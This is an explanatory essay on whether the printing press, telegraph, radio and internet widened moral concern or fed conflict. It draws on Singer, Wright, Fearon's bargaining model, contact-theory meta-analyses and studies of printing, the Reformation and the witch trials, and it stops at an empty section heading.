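# Did the printing press, telegraph, radio and internet widen moral concern or enable conflict?

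## What is a moral circle, and how could anyone tell whether a medium widened it?

Printing spread through Europe from the middle of the fifteenth century, the electric telegraph from the 1840s, radio broadcasting from the 1920s and the public internet from the 1990s. Each was a communication revolution, a technology that makes sending messages much cheaper or faster, or lets them travel much farther. Each had admirers who expected people to quarrel less once they could talk more. Samuel Morse, who developed the American telegraph, wrote that it would make "one neighborhood of the whole country". The media-history textbook *Revolutions in Communication* (2025) describes much of the early talk about the telegraph, radio and the internet as cringe-worthy enthusiasm. Other writers expected the same inventions to bring more quarrels. Much of the argument depends on what a medium might have improved.

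The moral circle is the set of beings whose interests a person or society treats as mattering for their own sake. A farmer who keeps feeding a horse after it is too old to pull a plow has probably put it inside the circle, because the farmer no longer needs its labor. The nineteenth-century historian W. E. H. Lecky wrote of concern spreading outward from the family to class, nation, humanity and finally animals, and the philosopher Peter Singer made the image famous in his 1981 book *The Expanding Circle*.

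In a passage reprinted on an animal ethics blog as *Peter Singer on the Expanding Circle* (2004), Singer makes the historical claim that altruism has broadened from family and tribe to nation and race, and that people are beginning to recognize obligations to all human beings. He also makes the moral claim that it should keep broadening until it includes every being that can feel pleasure or pain, which means most animals, though perhaps not oysters. Inclusion means that similar interests, above all the interest in avoiding pain, get equal weight. A mouse would still not be entitled to the same treatment as a human, since humans have interests in education or future plans that mice lack. Evidence about media can bear only on the historical claim. According to the publisher's summary of the 2011 edition of *The Expanding Circle*, Singer attributes moral progress to the human capacity for reasoning.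 That explanation does not depend on print or radio, though a medium that carries arguments further might speed up the progress.

A related idea, moral universalism, is the degree to which people treat strangers as they treat family, neighbors and compatriots. It depends on how steeply their concern falls off with distance, whereas the moral circle includes everyone who counts at all. Someone can sincerely believe that every child on earth matters and still give 90% of their charitable donations to their own town.

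### Caring, cooperating and not fighting

Caring about more beings, cooperating with more people and fighting less are different changes, and each can happen without the others, though writers on this subject often fail to distinguish them. The Canadian economic historian Harold Innis (1949), in *The Bias of Communication*, described how the Assyrian empire deported conquered peoples on a large scale to stamp out local cultures, and how trade then increased. More people exchanged goods over a wider territory, but the rulers need not have cared about any of them. Concern can also lead to fighting, as when a government goes to war to stop a massacre abroad. Two governments that loathe each other may keep the peace for decades because each fears the other's weapons.

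So a telegraph line that doubles trade has not necessarily widened anyone's moral circle, and a war does not prove that a circle shrank.

### The optimists

The American journalist Robert Wright (2001) based the optimistic case on game theory in *The Storm Before the Calm*, the introduction to his book *Nonzero*. In a zero-sum game, such as tennis, one player's gain is the other's loss. In a non-zero-sum game, the players can gain together or lose together, like the three astronauts of the crippled Apollo 13, who would all get home or all die. In Wright's account of history, new technologies repeatedly make possible new kinds of exchange that could benefit both sides. People then develop social structures to realize those benefits, and end up in larger webs of interdependence. He traces this pattern back at least 15,000 years.

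Wright (2006) extends this theory of cooperation to morality in a talk, *Progress is not a zero-sum game*. He pointed out that the citizens of one Greek city once regarded those of another as subhuman, that they later came to see all Greeks as human but not Persians, and that most people in his audience would now include everyone. He credits interdependence, arguing that people are kinder to those whose welfare rises with their own. As an example, he said that he didn't want to bomb Japan because the Japanese had built his car, and added that he was only half joking.

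A moral circle contains beings who matter for their own sake, but Wright says outright that his view of morality boils down to self-interest. If people would stop tolerating the Japanese once the car factory closed, trade has produced good behavior without widening the circle. Habits of decency may outlast the interests that started them, but that needs separate evidence.

People also have to recognize that they are interdependent. In a later essay, *Why We Think They Hate Us*, Wright argued that people put themselves in others' shoes when they see a relationship as win-win and stop when they see it as win-lose. Television distorts that perception. An American who meets few Muslims sees flag-burners on the news, correctly judges them hostile, and extends that judgment to a vast population with whom Americans share interests. So on Wright's own theory, a medium can narrow concern even when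 people's interests overlap. The philosopher Richard Joyce replied that people who are in a position to cooperate may not do so, and that one may sometimes gain more by robbing the other. In his example, two strangers meet on a mountain path, one short of food and the other short of water. They could trade, but they could also walk on, or one could knock the other down and take everything.

In *The Empathic Civilization*, the social critic Jeremy Rifkin (2009) emphasizes empathy, whereas Wright emphasizes self-interest. Rifkin argues that new communication systems have repeatedly combined with new sources of energy to create more complex societies, which brought diverse people together and heightened their empathy. He says these societies also use ever more energy, which now threatens the climate. His opening example is the Christmas truce of 1914, when German and British soldiers in Flanders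 sang carols to each other, climbed out of their trenches and exchanged cigarettes. The truce is good evidence that enemies can feel for one another, but poor evidence about media, because in many places the trenches were thirty to fifty yards apart and the men communicated by shouting.

### The doubters

Innis argued that media differ in more than how much they carry. Heavy, durable materials such as stone and clay preserve knowledge over time and favor religion and continuity, while light ones such as papyrus carry it over space and favor administration and empire. Whoever controls a difficult script or a scarce material holds what he called a monopoly of knowledge, which a new medium may break. In his account, a medium first changes who can govern whom, but it can also change morals for the better. He credited the abstractness of alphabetic writing with allowing the ancient Hebrews to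 move from blood relationship to universal ethical standards, though he also wrote that improvements in communication make understanding harder.

Innis influenced Marshall McLuhan, the media theorist who popularized the phrase "global village". McLuhan described the village as divisive, though many readers have taken the phrase as a promise. Bastos (2021), in *From Global Village to Identity Tribes*, traces how internet scholars first used the image for a world that networks would integrate, then turned in the late 2010s to talk of tribes and polarization. Bastos attributes the early optimism to McLuhan himself. But McLuhan (1967) said in an interview that the village "absolutely insures maximal disagreement on all points" and called it far more divisive than any nationalism. Two years later, in an interview excerpted in *A dictionary of Marshall McLuhan's quotations*, he allowed that the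 disagreement would come with "creative dialog". In *Marshall McLuhan in Conversation with Mike McManus* (1977), he said that no evidence from any situation showed people liking each other more as they got closer. He pointed to Quebec and Ireland and called radio one of the century's big "violence-makers". McLuhan offered examples and aphorisms but no counts, so his claims are better treated as hypotheses than as findings.

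In *Nexus* (2024), the historian Yuval Noah Harari criticizes a view held by many optimists, which he calls the naive view of information. It holds that enough information leads to truth, and that truth leads to both power and wisdom, so deluded networks lose out in the long run. Harari argues that large networks have usually relied on fictions to bind their members and keep order. Nazi Germany and Stalin's Soviet Union were among the strongest networks ever built, and he thinks neither was bound to collapse. If he is right, a medium can greatly expand cooperation that is then used for killing.

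The two camps disagree less than their reputations suggest. Wright later complained, in Nonzero's *Is Everything Falling Apart?*, that readers remembered only the optimistic half of his book. The book had argued that information technology fragments and integrates groups at the same time, as printing did when it helped Luther split the Catholic church and bind Protestants across borders. Wright has also come to treat wider moral concern as something people must work for. His 2026 book *The God Test*, which he discussed in Rozenshtein and Wright's *Scaling Laws* (2026), argues that coping with artificial intelligence will require new international governance and an expansion of moral perspective, which implies that the technology won't bring about that expansion by itself.

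### Measuring the outcomes

Psychologists measure the width of the moral circle with questionnaires. In the best known, the Moral Expansiveness Scale, respondents sort thirty entities into four zones, ranging from the inner circle of moral concern to outside moral concern altogether. The entities include a family member, a foreign citizen, a murderer, a chimpanzee and a redwood tree. Each placement scores from three points for the inner circle down to zero for the outside, so totals run from 0 to 90. The obvious weakness is that respondents give up nothing by placing a redwood in the inner circle.

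Economists therefore ask people to split a fixed sum of money between, say, a random compatriot and a random person from anywhere in the world. They tell respondents that both people are equally well off, so that need does not affect the split. Someone who splits the money evenly counts as a full universalist. Some versions use real money, but others use hypothetical sums and so share some of the questionnaire's weakness.

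Researchers can measure hostility by counting hate crimes and battle deaths. Hate crimes are offenses that people commit because of the victim's group, usually an outgroup, meaning a group the offender sees as different from their own. Police counts depend on victims reporting these crimes and officers recording them, so a new medium that makes reporting easier can raise the count even if the number of crimes does not rise. For war, the widely used Uppsala Conflict Data Program classifies a dispute as an armed conflict if it causes at least 25 battle deaths in a year, and as a war if it causes at least 1,000. Battle deaths exclude deaths from famine, and massacres of civilians are counted separately.

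Affective polarization is dislike and distrust of supporters of the other political side, as distinct from disagreement about policy. Researchers usually measure it by asking people to rate each party from 0 (cold) to 100 (warm) and subtracting the rival party's rating from that of their own. Someone who gives their own party 80 and the rival 30 scores 50. The gap can widen because people have warmed to their own side, and it can be wide without any public disorder.

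Studies report their results in two units, odds and standard deviations. The odds of an event are the chance that it happens divided by the chance that it does not, so doubling the odds of something with a 20 percent chance raises the chance to 33 percent, not 40. A standard deviation measures how widely scores spread around their average. A shift of a tenth of a standard deviation, a common size for media effects, would move a person from the middle of a typical population past about 4 percent of it.

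### Telling cause from coincidence

Imagine a country where a radio station opens and the harvest fails in 1930. In its lowland towns, attacks on a religious minority rise from 40 per 100,000 people in 1929 to 60 in 1931. A before-and-after comparison would attribute all 20 additional attacks per 100,000 to the station, even though hunger may have led townspeople to attack the minority without any encouragement from the broadcasts.

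Comparing listeners with non-listeners does not help much, because people who already hated the minority may have been the most likely to buy a radio. Towns behind a mountain ridge, where the signal is poor, offer a better comparison. Attacks there rose by 15, from 38 to 53. This is a natural experiment, in which chance or geography, rather than the researcher, decides who is exposed to something. If the bad harvest affected both groups of towns alike, the lowlands' better reception explains why attacks rose by 5 more there.

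Some people behind the ridge also listened, so the difference of 5 attacks per 100,000 understates radio's effect. If 70 percent of lowlanders listened and 20 percent of people behind the ridge did, a gap of 50 percentage points in listening corresponds to a gap of 5 attacks. Going from no listeners to universal listening would then add 5 ÷ 0.5 = 10 attacks per 100,000. At 70 percent listening, radio accounts for 7 of the lowlands' 20 additional attacks and the harvest for 13, so the before-and-after figure of 20 was nearly three times radio's effect.

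The ridge serves here as an instrumental variable, a factor that changes exposure to a medium but, by assumption, affects the outcome in no other way. If the ridge also kept out grain traders, or rioters from the next province, the calculation wrongly attributes their effects to radio. Statistics alone cannot show whether the assumption holds, so a reader has to consider what else the ridge affected. If lowlanders repeated the broadcasts to relatives across the ridge, the two groups differed less in exposure than the listening figures suggest, and the estimate is too low.

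### One year and one century

Now suppose that the attacks shock the country's parliament, which in 1935 passes a law protecting the minority and sends police to enforce it everywhere. Attacks then decline by the same amount on both sides of the ridge. The broadcasts set off this decline, and it may matter more than everything that happened in 1931. But comparing the two sides, which isolates a short-run effect well, cannot detect an effect that reaches the whole country at once.

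A medium's effects can also change direction as people adjust to it. Rivals open their own radio stations, governments license or seize them, and listeners grow warier or more credulous. *Revolutions in Communication* recounts that Elizabeth Eisenstein, the historian of printing, called printing a "long revolution" with cumulative effects. Effects that build up over generations may not resemble those of the first ten years.

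Over a century, though, there is no comparison group. Literacy, wages, states and weapons all change along with the media, and there have been only a handful of communication revolutions to compare, most of them overlapping. The optimists' theories make testing harder still because they fit almost any record. Rifkin calls the progress of empathy irregular but its trajectory clear. Wright expects turbulence before a new and higher equilibrium, so a peaceful decade supports his theory and a violent one can be explained as the turbulence he predicted. His introduction gives no date by which the new equilibrium should have arrived.

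## Why might easier communication bring peace, and why might it bring conflict?

Claims about centuries of moral progress are hard to test, but they depend on smaller claims about how a message changes what people do, which researchers can examine one at a time. The most precise of these smaller claims concerns war. In *Rationalist Explanations for War* (1995), the political scientist James Fearon tried to explain why governments sometimes fight even when the leaders on both sides are rational. War destroys lives and property, so two governments that agreed in advance on its likely outcome could both do better by settling without fighting.

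### Two sides and a prize

Suppose A and B dispute a territory worth 100 to each. A would win a war with probability 0.6, the winner would take everything, and fighting would cost each side 10. A can expect 0.6 × 100 − 10 = 50 from a war, and B can expect 0.4 × 100 − 10 = 30. A should accept any settlement that gives it more than 50, and B should accept any that leaves it more than 30, which means giving A less than 70. Both sides therefore prefer any division that gives A between 50 and 70 to war. This set of settlements is called the bargaining range, and its width, 20, is the sum of the two sides' costs.

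Now suppose B believes that A's chance of winning is only 0.3. B expects 0.7 × 100 − 10 = 60 from a war, so it will concede at most 40. A knows its real chance and will accept no less than 50, so no deal is possible. If B learns A's real chance, both sides will again accept any deal that gives A between 50 and 70.

B's error had to be fairly large to rule out a settlement. Had B put A's chance at 0.5, it would have conceded up to 60, and the two could still have settled. Over-optimism rules out a settlement only when the two sides' estimates of A's chance differ by more than the combined costs of war as a share of the prize, here 0.2. Better information should therefore matter most when the costs of war are small compared with the prize.

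The calculation assumes that leaders do not enjoy gambling and that they can divide the prize. Fearon thought both assumptions reasonable for most disputes. Governments can offer money or link one issue to another, as when the United States bought Alaska from Russia, and Mafia families have used lotteries to share out construction contracts. A throne is harder to split, but Powell (2006) argued that even indivisible prizes don't explain war by themselves. Two claimants could toss a coin for the throne, so the obstacle to peace is that the loser might fight anyway.

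### Bluffing

Much of Fearon's article is about why A and B may not tell each other what they know, even if true information can restore the range. Two rational governments with the same facts should arrive at the same odds of winning for each side, so if they disagree, at least one is keeping a secret. Both would avoid the losses of war by pooling their knowledge, but each also wants a larger share of the prize, which gives it a reason to seem stronger than it is.

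A government sometimes can't reveal its strength even when it wants to. Before the war of 1904, Russia's leaders were almost certain they could beat Japan, while Japan's chief of staff thought Japan had about a 50% chance of winning if it attacked immediately. Japan had better intelligence about Russian forces and knew much more about its own recently reformed army. Japan repeatedly offered compromises, but Russia refused them. The Russians had no reason to believe a Japanese announcement that the army was better than it looked, and explaining the war plan would have ruined it.

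A government may also be unsure how costly its rival would find a war. In this example, A's chance of winning is still 0.6 and both sides accept that figure, but A thinks there is a 60 percent chance that war would cost B 30 rather than 10. A makes a single demand, and B gives in or fights. B will give in to a demand for 70 in either case, assuming it chooses peace when war would leave it equally well off. It will give in to a demand for 90 only if its cost is 30. If its cost is 10, it will fight, and war is worth 50 to A. Demanding 90 is therefore worth 0.6 × 90 + 0.4 × 50 = 74 to A on average, which is more than 70, so A makes the larger demand and accepts a 40 percent risk of war.

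If B can send a free message first, it will want to say its cost is 10 even if its cost is really 30, because it would rather face a demand for 70 than one for 90. A therefore learns nothing from the message and demands 90 as before. Fearon proved more generally that, in his model, costless announcements do not change the risk of war, provided that A does not choose among demands at random. The result may not hold when two states deal with each other often enough for a reputation to be worth keeping.

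Sending a threat faster or more often would not make it more believable if a bluffer could send the same message. A government can make a threat believable by doing something a bluffer would be unwilling to do, such as mobilizing troops or making the threat in public, so that backing down would embarrass it at home. These signals may increase the danger, since they work partly by creating a real risk of war. A mass press might make a leader's threats more believable but also harder to withdraw. In a diplomatic crisis, a faster private line and a larger public audience could therefore have quite different effects.

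If a new medium let A check B's claims, A would gain most in this example. It would demand 70 or 90 depending on what it learned, never fight, and average 82 instead of 74. B would still get no more than it could expect from fighting. A state whose rivals had overestimated its toughness would lose from these checks, so it would have a reason to obstruct them, whether the go-between was a diplomat or an AI negotiator.

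Fearon noted a problem with the part of his account about military strength. If secrets about strength were often important, leaders should sometimes conclude that a stubborn rival is stronger than they had thought, but he knew of no clear case of this in any international crisis. He suggested that leaders' limited ability to judge a complicated situation may matter more than secrets do. Better information could then help more, but only if leaders revise their estimates when they get it.

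### Promises without a policeman

In a commitment problem, two sides fail to agree because one cannot trust the other to keep the deal later, even when both know all the facts. Suppose the territory yields 100 this year and 100 next year, and whoever wins a war this year keeps the income from both. Both sides know that A's chance of winning is 0.3 now and will be 0.9 next year. B can expect 0.7 × 200 − 10 = 130 from attacking now. If B waits, A can take everything next year, because B would expect 0.1 × 100 − 10 = 0 from fighting. The most A can offer B for waiting is all of this year's 100, so B attacks.

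Both would have preferred a deal that gave B this year's 100 and 40 of next year's income, since B would have had 140 instead of 130, and A 60 instead of 50. But next year A would have no reason to hand over the 40. In this account, B attacks to avoid the peace terms it would have to accept from a stronger A, not because it expects A to attack later.

Fearon found a similar difficulty in Finland's refusal in 1939 to cede some tiny islands that Stalin seems to have wanted for the defense of Leningrad. One of the Finns' main reasons was that they couldn't trust Stalin not to use the islands to press for more. If striking first brings a large advantage, there may also be no agreement that both sides would keep. In the one-year dispute, if A's chance of winning were 0.75 when it attacked and 0.45 when B did, A would refrain from attacking only if it got at least 65, but B would concede at most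 55.

Messages alone don't solve these problems, because neither side is missing any information. A rising state can sometimes give up part of its future strength, and European powers that gained territory sometimes let their rivals make compensating gains. An outside power could also punish a state that broke its promise. Easier communication might help outsiders notice the breach and organize the punishment. If so, the weaker side should benefit, since it most needs a believable promise.

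Fearon deliberately treated each state as one rational actor. That leaves out leaders who collect the benefits of a war while soldiers and citizens bear the losses, and those leaders may reject a deal that would be good for their country. Gartzke (1999), in *War Is in the Error Term*, argued that Fearon's conditions are necessary for war but not sufficient, and that chance partly determines which disputes end in war. If so, a medium's effect should appear in the rate of war across many disputes, and one crisis that ended well or badly is weak evidence of that effect.

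### Crowds

Talking can solve some problems. Fearon thought it farfetched that two states would fail to arrange peace if each would keep it as long as the other did. Large groups of people find it harder to coordinate in this way.

Say that a thousand people in a town would each march against the governor if at least five hundred others marched. Each of them gets a letter inviting them to the square on Sunday. They don't know whether their neighbors got the same letter, so all thousand may stay home. A loudspeaker announcement in the crowded market would give them the same facts about the march, but everyone would see everyone else hear it. That creates common knowledge, which is what everyone knows, knows that others know, and so on. In *Rational Ritual*, the game theorist Michael Chwe (2001) argues that people need common knowledge to coordinate, because each wants to take part only if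 others do. An article about the book, *From Weddings to Football the Value of Communal Activities*, applies the idea to a televised presidential inauguration. Viewers see who the president is and know that the rest of the country is watching too.

The same logic applies whatever the purpose. A broadcast appeal can raise money for a hospital when each donor would give only if enough others gave to get it built. It can also bring out more protesters than the police could arrest. And it can assure people who would never attack their neighbors alone that others will join them, which is one way hate radio might work. Chwe writes that he is more likely to support an authority, "either existing or insurgent", the more others support it.

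When messages become easier to send, the people who gain most should be those who can reach a large audience whose members know that many others are hearing the same message. A government that owns the only radio transmitter gains from radio, but if anyone can broadcast, its opponents gain too. Easy-to-send private messages should help both sides less. Splitting one audience among a thousand channels could also reduce common knowledge, since viewers would no longer know what their neighbors had seen.

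### Contact between groups

Messages can change how people bargain or act in crowds without changing how they feel about one another. The psychologist Gordon Allport argued in 1954 that meeting members of an outgroup could reduce prejudice if the groups had equal status in the situation, shared common goals, cooperated, and had the support of authorities, law or custom. Strangers of different religions repairing a well together for equal pay might meet these conditions, while a landlord collecting rent from tenants of another religion would not.

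*A Meta-Analytic Test of Intergroup Contact Theory* (Pettigrew and Tropp, 2006) combined 515 studies covering about 250,000 people in 38 countries. People who had more contact with another group tended to be less prejudiced against it. The average correlation was about −0.21, where 0 would mean no relation and −1 a perfect inverse one. It was −0.29 in programs designed around Allport's conditions and −0.20 elsewhere, so Pettigrew and Tropp concluded that the conditions help but are not essential.

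Contact and lower prejudice might go together because tolerant people seek out more contact. But Pettigrew and Tropp found a stronger correlation between contact and prejudice, −0.28, where participants had no choice about the contact. They also checked whether researchers had left disappointing results unpublished, and most of the checks were reassuring. After one statistical adjustment, the overall correlation almost disappeared, although a weaker one remained among the better-controlled studies.

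Only 5 percent of the studies were experiments, and few of those followed people for even a day. In *What we have learned since Pettigrew and Tropp*, Paluck, Green and Green (2019) therefore looked for studies that had assigned contact at random and measured its effects at least a day after it began, and found 27. Contact reduced prejudice by 0.39 standard deviations on average. The reduction was 0.25 for prejudice against racial, ethnic or religious groups or immigrants, and larger for prejudice against disabled people.

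Worryingly, the larger studies behind this average tended to find smaller effects. In the three studies whose researchers had published their analysis plans in advance, the average effect was 0.016, practically zero, compared with 0.45 in the rest. Three studies are too few to settle the matter, but their researchers had the least freedom to pick a flattering result. In one of them, low-income Christian and Muslim men in northern Nigeria took computer classes together for 16 weeks, and their prejudice did not change. They did discriminate less than men in single-religion classes, but this was because the single-religion classes had made men discriminate more than those who took no class.

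No experiment that met the reviewers' standard had varied Allport's conditions, so nobody knows whether he was right about them. Nor had any tested racial or ethnic contact among people over 25. Both reviews also counted only face-to-face interaction, which excludes contact through media. Allport had warned that with merely casual contact, "the more contact the more trouble". Paluck, Green and Green describe another experiment, in which the researcher arranged for people to speak Spanish at commuter train stations. Non-Hispanic passengers who were exposed to the Spanish speakers without interacting with them became more prejudiced. Hearing a voice on the radio or reading a stranger's post is closer to that kind of exposure than to face-to-face interaction.

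If Allport was right, easier communication helps an outgroup when it leads other people to work with the group's members as equals, but it may harm them when it only makes the group more visible.

### Choosing one's company

Even when a medium could support good contact, people still choose whom they talk to. Van Alstyne and Brynjolfsson (1997), in *Electronic Communities*, modeled that choice when many writers still expected the internet to produce a global village. Each person in their model has an interest and can keep up with only a few others. When distance limits communication, people talk to their neighbors, whose interests vary. Once distance stops mattering, they can spend their limited time with people who share their interests.

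In one example, twelve people are split evenly among three interests. The two researchers measure how similar any two people's knowledge is, from 0 for nothing in common to 1 for the same mix of topics. The average is 0.77 when people have only local links, and it falls to 0.27 when they can link worldwide and prefer people who share their interest. A second index, which measures how separate the communities are, rises from 0.35 to its maximum of 1. Both final scores are the same as for twelve people who never communicate. The connected people know more about their own subject than the isolated people do, but they know nothing about the other two.

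Even a mild preference for similar people can separate communities. If everyone can contact anyone in the world but has time for two contacts, average similarity is 0.69 when people don't care whom they talk to, 0.44 when they reserve one contact for people like themselves, and 0.25 when they reserve both. If people had time for more contacts but spent it on the same sort of people, the communities would remain just as separate.

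Whether easier communication separates people depends largely on how much attention they have and how much variety they want. With unlimited attention, worldwide access would give everyone the same knowledge. And if people want more variety than their neighborhood offers, easier communication mixes them instead of separating them. Van Alstyne and Brynjolfsson said explicitly that fragmentation was only one possible outcome, but they suspected that tastes would narrow with use, as when someone who likes wine in general comes to care only about fine burgundy.

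In this model, easier communication benefits people with rare interests who are scattered over a large area. The paper's examples include particle physicists, *Star Trek* fans and members of militia groups, who are too thinly spread to meet without a network. People who already have something valuable to offer may gain even more. Everyone would like to talk to the leading experts, but the experts have limited time and may spend it on one another, leaving beginners with other beginners. Neighbors give each other less attention. The model doesn't include hostility, though, so neighbors who know less about each other need not think worse of each other.

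## Did printing spread persecution and religious division?

Around 1450 Johann Gutenberg built Europe's first press with movable type in the German city of Mainz. By 1500, 60 of the continent's 100 largest cities had a press. By then printers had produced nearly eight million books, perhaps more than scribes had copied in the previous thousand years, as the economic historian Rubin (2012) notes in *Printing and Protestants*.

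Prices kept falling long after that. In an article for LSE, the London university, the economist Jeremiah Dittmar and the data scientist Skipper Seabold estimate that book prices fell by 2.4 percent a year for more than a century, or about 90 percent over a hundred years. Allowing for changes in content, format and illustration, they put the fall at 1.7 percent a year. Almost all the earliest printed books were in Latin, but by the late 1500s scholars and popular authors were publishing in the languages people spoke.

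Cheap print especially helped the Reformation, Martin Luther's revolt against the pope's authority. The revolt began in 1517 and split western Christianity into Catholics and Protestants. Luther's supporters wrote pamphlets of about eight pages, which readers could easily hide and could read aloud to people who could not read. *Rethinking “Distance From”* (Zhao, 2023) cites historians' estimate that printers produced some ten million pamphlets between 1518 and 1530.

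### What readers could compare

The historian Elizabeth Eisenstein stressed that printing let people compare several books side by side. *Elizabeth Eisenstein Features of Print Culture* (2017), a set of teaching slides from Lane Community College, uses maps as an example. Someone with only one map may not find an error in it until they get lost, while someone with five can compare them and draw a better one. Religious readers could compare texts in the same way, and in Eisenstein's words "contradictions became more visible" and divergent traditions became "more difficult to reconcile".

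Comparing sources could produce agreement in geography but schism in theology. Mapmakers who compare their maps tend to end up agreeing, because they can check them against the coastline. Two readers who discover that the Church Fathers contradict each other have no comparable check, and may side with different Fathers.

Eisenstein also thought that print loosened people's ties to their parish while letting them join distant causes that had no local supporters. These people resemble the scattered enthusiasts in Van Alstyne and Brynjolfsson's model, who find each other once distance stops mattering. But she was careful about how much she could prove. In *The Printing Revolution in Early Modern Europe*, she distinguished estimating the increase in books, which historians can do, from deciding how the books changed people's thinking. In an early article, she called her own speculations "certainly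 still shaky".

### Presses and Protestants

Rubin tried to measure one of these effects by recording which cities in Central and Western Europe had a press by 1500 and which were Protestant in 1530, 1560 and 1600. In the raw data, cities with a press were somewhat less likely to turn Protestant, though the gap could be chance. But printers had settled in large cities and in cities with bishops, which tended to stay Catholic for other reasons. The Church was also one of their best customers, and its orders included the indulgences that Luther would attack. After Rubin adjusted for size, bishops, universities, trade and location, cities with a press were 9.4 percentage points more likely to be Protestant by 1560 and 11 points more likely by 1600. He found no clear effect for 1530, when pamphlets should have mattered most.

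Rubin suspected that his analysis still omitted something, such as how literate each city had been before printing, so he used distance from Mainz as an instrumental variable. Most early printers were Gutenberg's apprentices and partners, who kept the alloy for casting type secret, so the technology spread outward from Mainz. If distance from Mainz affected a city's religion only by making a press more or less likely, it can be used to isolate the effect of the press, like the mountain ridge in the radio example.

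In the published version of *Printing and Protestants*, Rubin (2014) estimates that cities with a press by 1500 were at least 29 percentage points more likely to be Protestant by 1600. His working paper suggests that the effect was larger at first and faded as presses spread to other cities, and as princes and the Catholic revival came to matter more.

Two results give reason to doubt the size of this effect. In the working paper, using the instrument raised the estimate for 1560 from 9.4 points to 43.6. Rubin suggests that unmeasured Church influence had been hiding most of the effect, which is plausible, but that influence would have to be large. When he tried another statistical method, the estimate for 1600 became negative, though it was too imprecise to distinguish from zero.

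Zhao questions the use of distance from Mainz as an instrument. More than 120 cities already had presses by 1480, so it is hard to see why being far from Mainz would still have kept a press out of a city in 1500. Zhao also examined a similar instrument, distance from Wittenberg, where Luther taught. When Zhao replaced Wittenberg with each of 25 other places, distance from 24 of them also predicted which cities turned Protestant. Cities closer to Rome, the pope's seat, were apparently more likely to do so. Zhao then simulated a country in which only distance from one random point affected the outcome. Distance from a second, irrelevant point was still statistically significant in about 94 percent of the runs.

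The replacement test concerns Wittenberg, not Mainz, and Rubin controlled for distance from Wittenberg and Zürich and for regional differences. Still, distance from Mainz may be correlated with almost anything that varies across Europe. Even if it is a good instrument, it can't show that pamphlets converted people. Dittmar's *Information Technology and Economic Change* found that cities with early presses grew 60 percent faster than otherwise similar cities between 1500 and 1600, and separate estimates using distance from Mainz as an instrument supported that finding. Presses may therefore have changed a city's religion partly by making it richer and attracting merchants, although Rubin found no link between distance from Mainz and growth in his sample.

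Other evidence comes from what printers chose to print. In *New media and competition*, Dittmar and Seabold (2019) compared cities by their number of printing firms and used the wording of books' often long titles to classify religious works as more Protestant or more Catholic. The data covered more than 190 cities and towns, 55 of which had printing before 1517, according to a column by the two that Naked Capitalism reposted as *Media, Markets and Institutional Change* (2015). Cities with more competing firms produced more Protestant material, even after Dittmar and Seabold accounted for how much each city had printed before and on what subjects.

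A tolerant city might attract both printers and Protestants, so the researchers also looked at what happened after printers died. A printer's death changes the competition in a town for reasons that usually have nothing to do with its religious mood, and the pattern still held. They argue that one additional firm cut local book prices by 25 percent, and that printers who could no longer make much money at the lower prices looked for something different to sell. On this account, how far the press divided Christians depended on who owned the presses and how many competitors those owners had.

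That division also had a cooperative side, and a town could leave the Catholic Church without killing anyone. According to LSE's article, the cities where Protestant ideas spread most were more likely to pass laws committing them to public schooling and poor relief.

### The hammer of witches

The witch trials are the clearest case against the press. Between 1450 and 1750 European courts tried about 90,000 people for witchcraft and executed about half of them. Ordinary people had believed in witches for centuries, but Church authorities had mostly refused to prosecute. During the fifteenth century some theologians developed a new theory, in which witches were members of a conspiracy with the devil rather than just village sorceresses. In 1487 Heinrich Kramer, a Dominican friar and inquisitor, turned that theory into a handbook, the *Malleus maleficarum*, or "Hammer of Witches". In it he told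 town magistrates how to investigate suspects, and he approved of torture, hearsay and indefinite detention, which courts ordinarily did not allow.

In 2024 three social scientists tested whether the *Malleus* had helped to spread witch trials. They recorded when, if ever, each of 553 cities in and around the Holy Roman Empire, a group of mostly German-speaking states, held its first witch trial. About a quarter of the cities held at least one. They also found 28 editions of the *Malleus*, printed in nine cities.

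Cities were more likely to hold their first trial when printers had recently issued more editions. The average was 1.09 editions in the previous ten years. A rise of one standard deviation, to 2.82, went with 29.7 percent higher odds that a city would hold its first trial that year. This difference is modest because the odds were small to begin with. If a city's chance was one in a thousand, it would rise to about 1.3 in a thousand. The association did not appear when the researchers counted only editions from the previous five years, which they took as a sign that people needed time to read the book and pass on its ideas.

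This is weak evidence that the *Malleus* caused the trials, because the study gives every city the same count of editions in a given year. In 1590, a town next door to a printer of the book and a town 300 miles away had the same count. The study therefore compares years when the book was popular with years when it was not. Printers issued it mainly in two periods, one ending in 1520 and the other from 1574 to 1620. Anything else that made Central Europeans more afraid of witches in those decades would produce the same pattern. The researchers allowed for battles, earlier trials and the weather, but those are unlikely to cover everything that changed.

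The researchers expected towns closer to where a printer had recently published the *Malleus* to be more likely to hold witch trials, but found no such relationship. Their explanation is that a book can travel, and its instructions are just as clear 300 miles from the press. More than 800 copies survive, so it clearly circulated. But Rubin, like Dittmar and Seabold, assumes that books were expensive to move between cities. Perhaps magistrates would pay to ship a legal manual, while nobody would pay to ship an eight-page pamphlet. If so, distance is a poor measure of who read the manual, and the study has no other way to compare cities that were exposed to it with cities that were not.

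Printers may also have published the *Malleus* because they expected people who already wanted witch trials to buy it. The researchers reply that only five of the nine cities that printed it held trials, and that three of those five held none after 1489. That is a good answer if printers were selling to their own towns. But the researchers themselves argue that the book traveled, which weakens their answer because a printer could have been selling to eager magistrates elsewhere.

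The associations with trade were much larger. Each standard deviation increase in how well connected a city's trading partners were was associated with roughly twelve times the odds of a first trial. Trials nearby also made a city more likely to start its own. Merchants and officials may have carried the practice from town to town, and magistrates may have waited to see whether their neighbors went first. But well-connected cities were also big cities, with more people to accuse and probably better records, and the main analysis does not control for population. Trade was also not always associated with higher odds, since members of the Hanseatic League, an alliance of northern trading cities, had 82 percent lower odds than other cities.

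Individual cases give more direct evidence that officials used the book. Nuremberg's council consulted it in 1489 when weighing charges against local residents, and authorities in Trier cited it to justify trials in the early 1580s. The theory could also spread without a press, though the book reached more towns than Kramer could have visited. In 1484, three years before it appeared, he went to Ravensburg and secured the execution of two women. A local chaplain who had worked with him then promoted a hunt in the surrounding region that killed dozens more.

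Opponents of the trials used the press too. The physician Johann Weyer argued in 1563 that many accused women were ill or deluded, and in 1631 the Jesuit Friedrich Spee argued that torture would make almost anyone confess. The researchers counted editions of the *Malleus* and, in a further check, nine other witch-hunting manuals, but not the books against them. Their counts are therefore evidence about the effect of witch-hunting manuals, but not about whether printing as a whole led to more or fewer trials.

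### Competing churches

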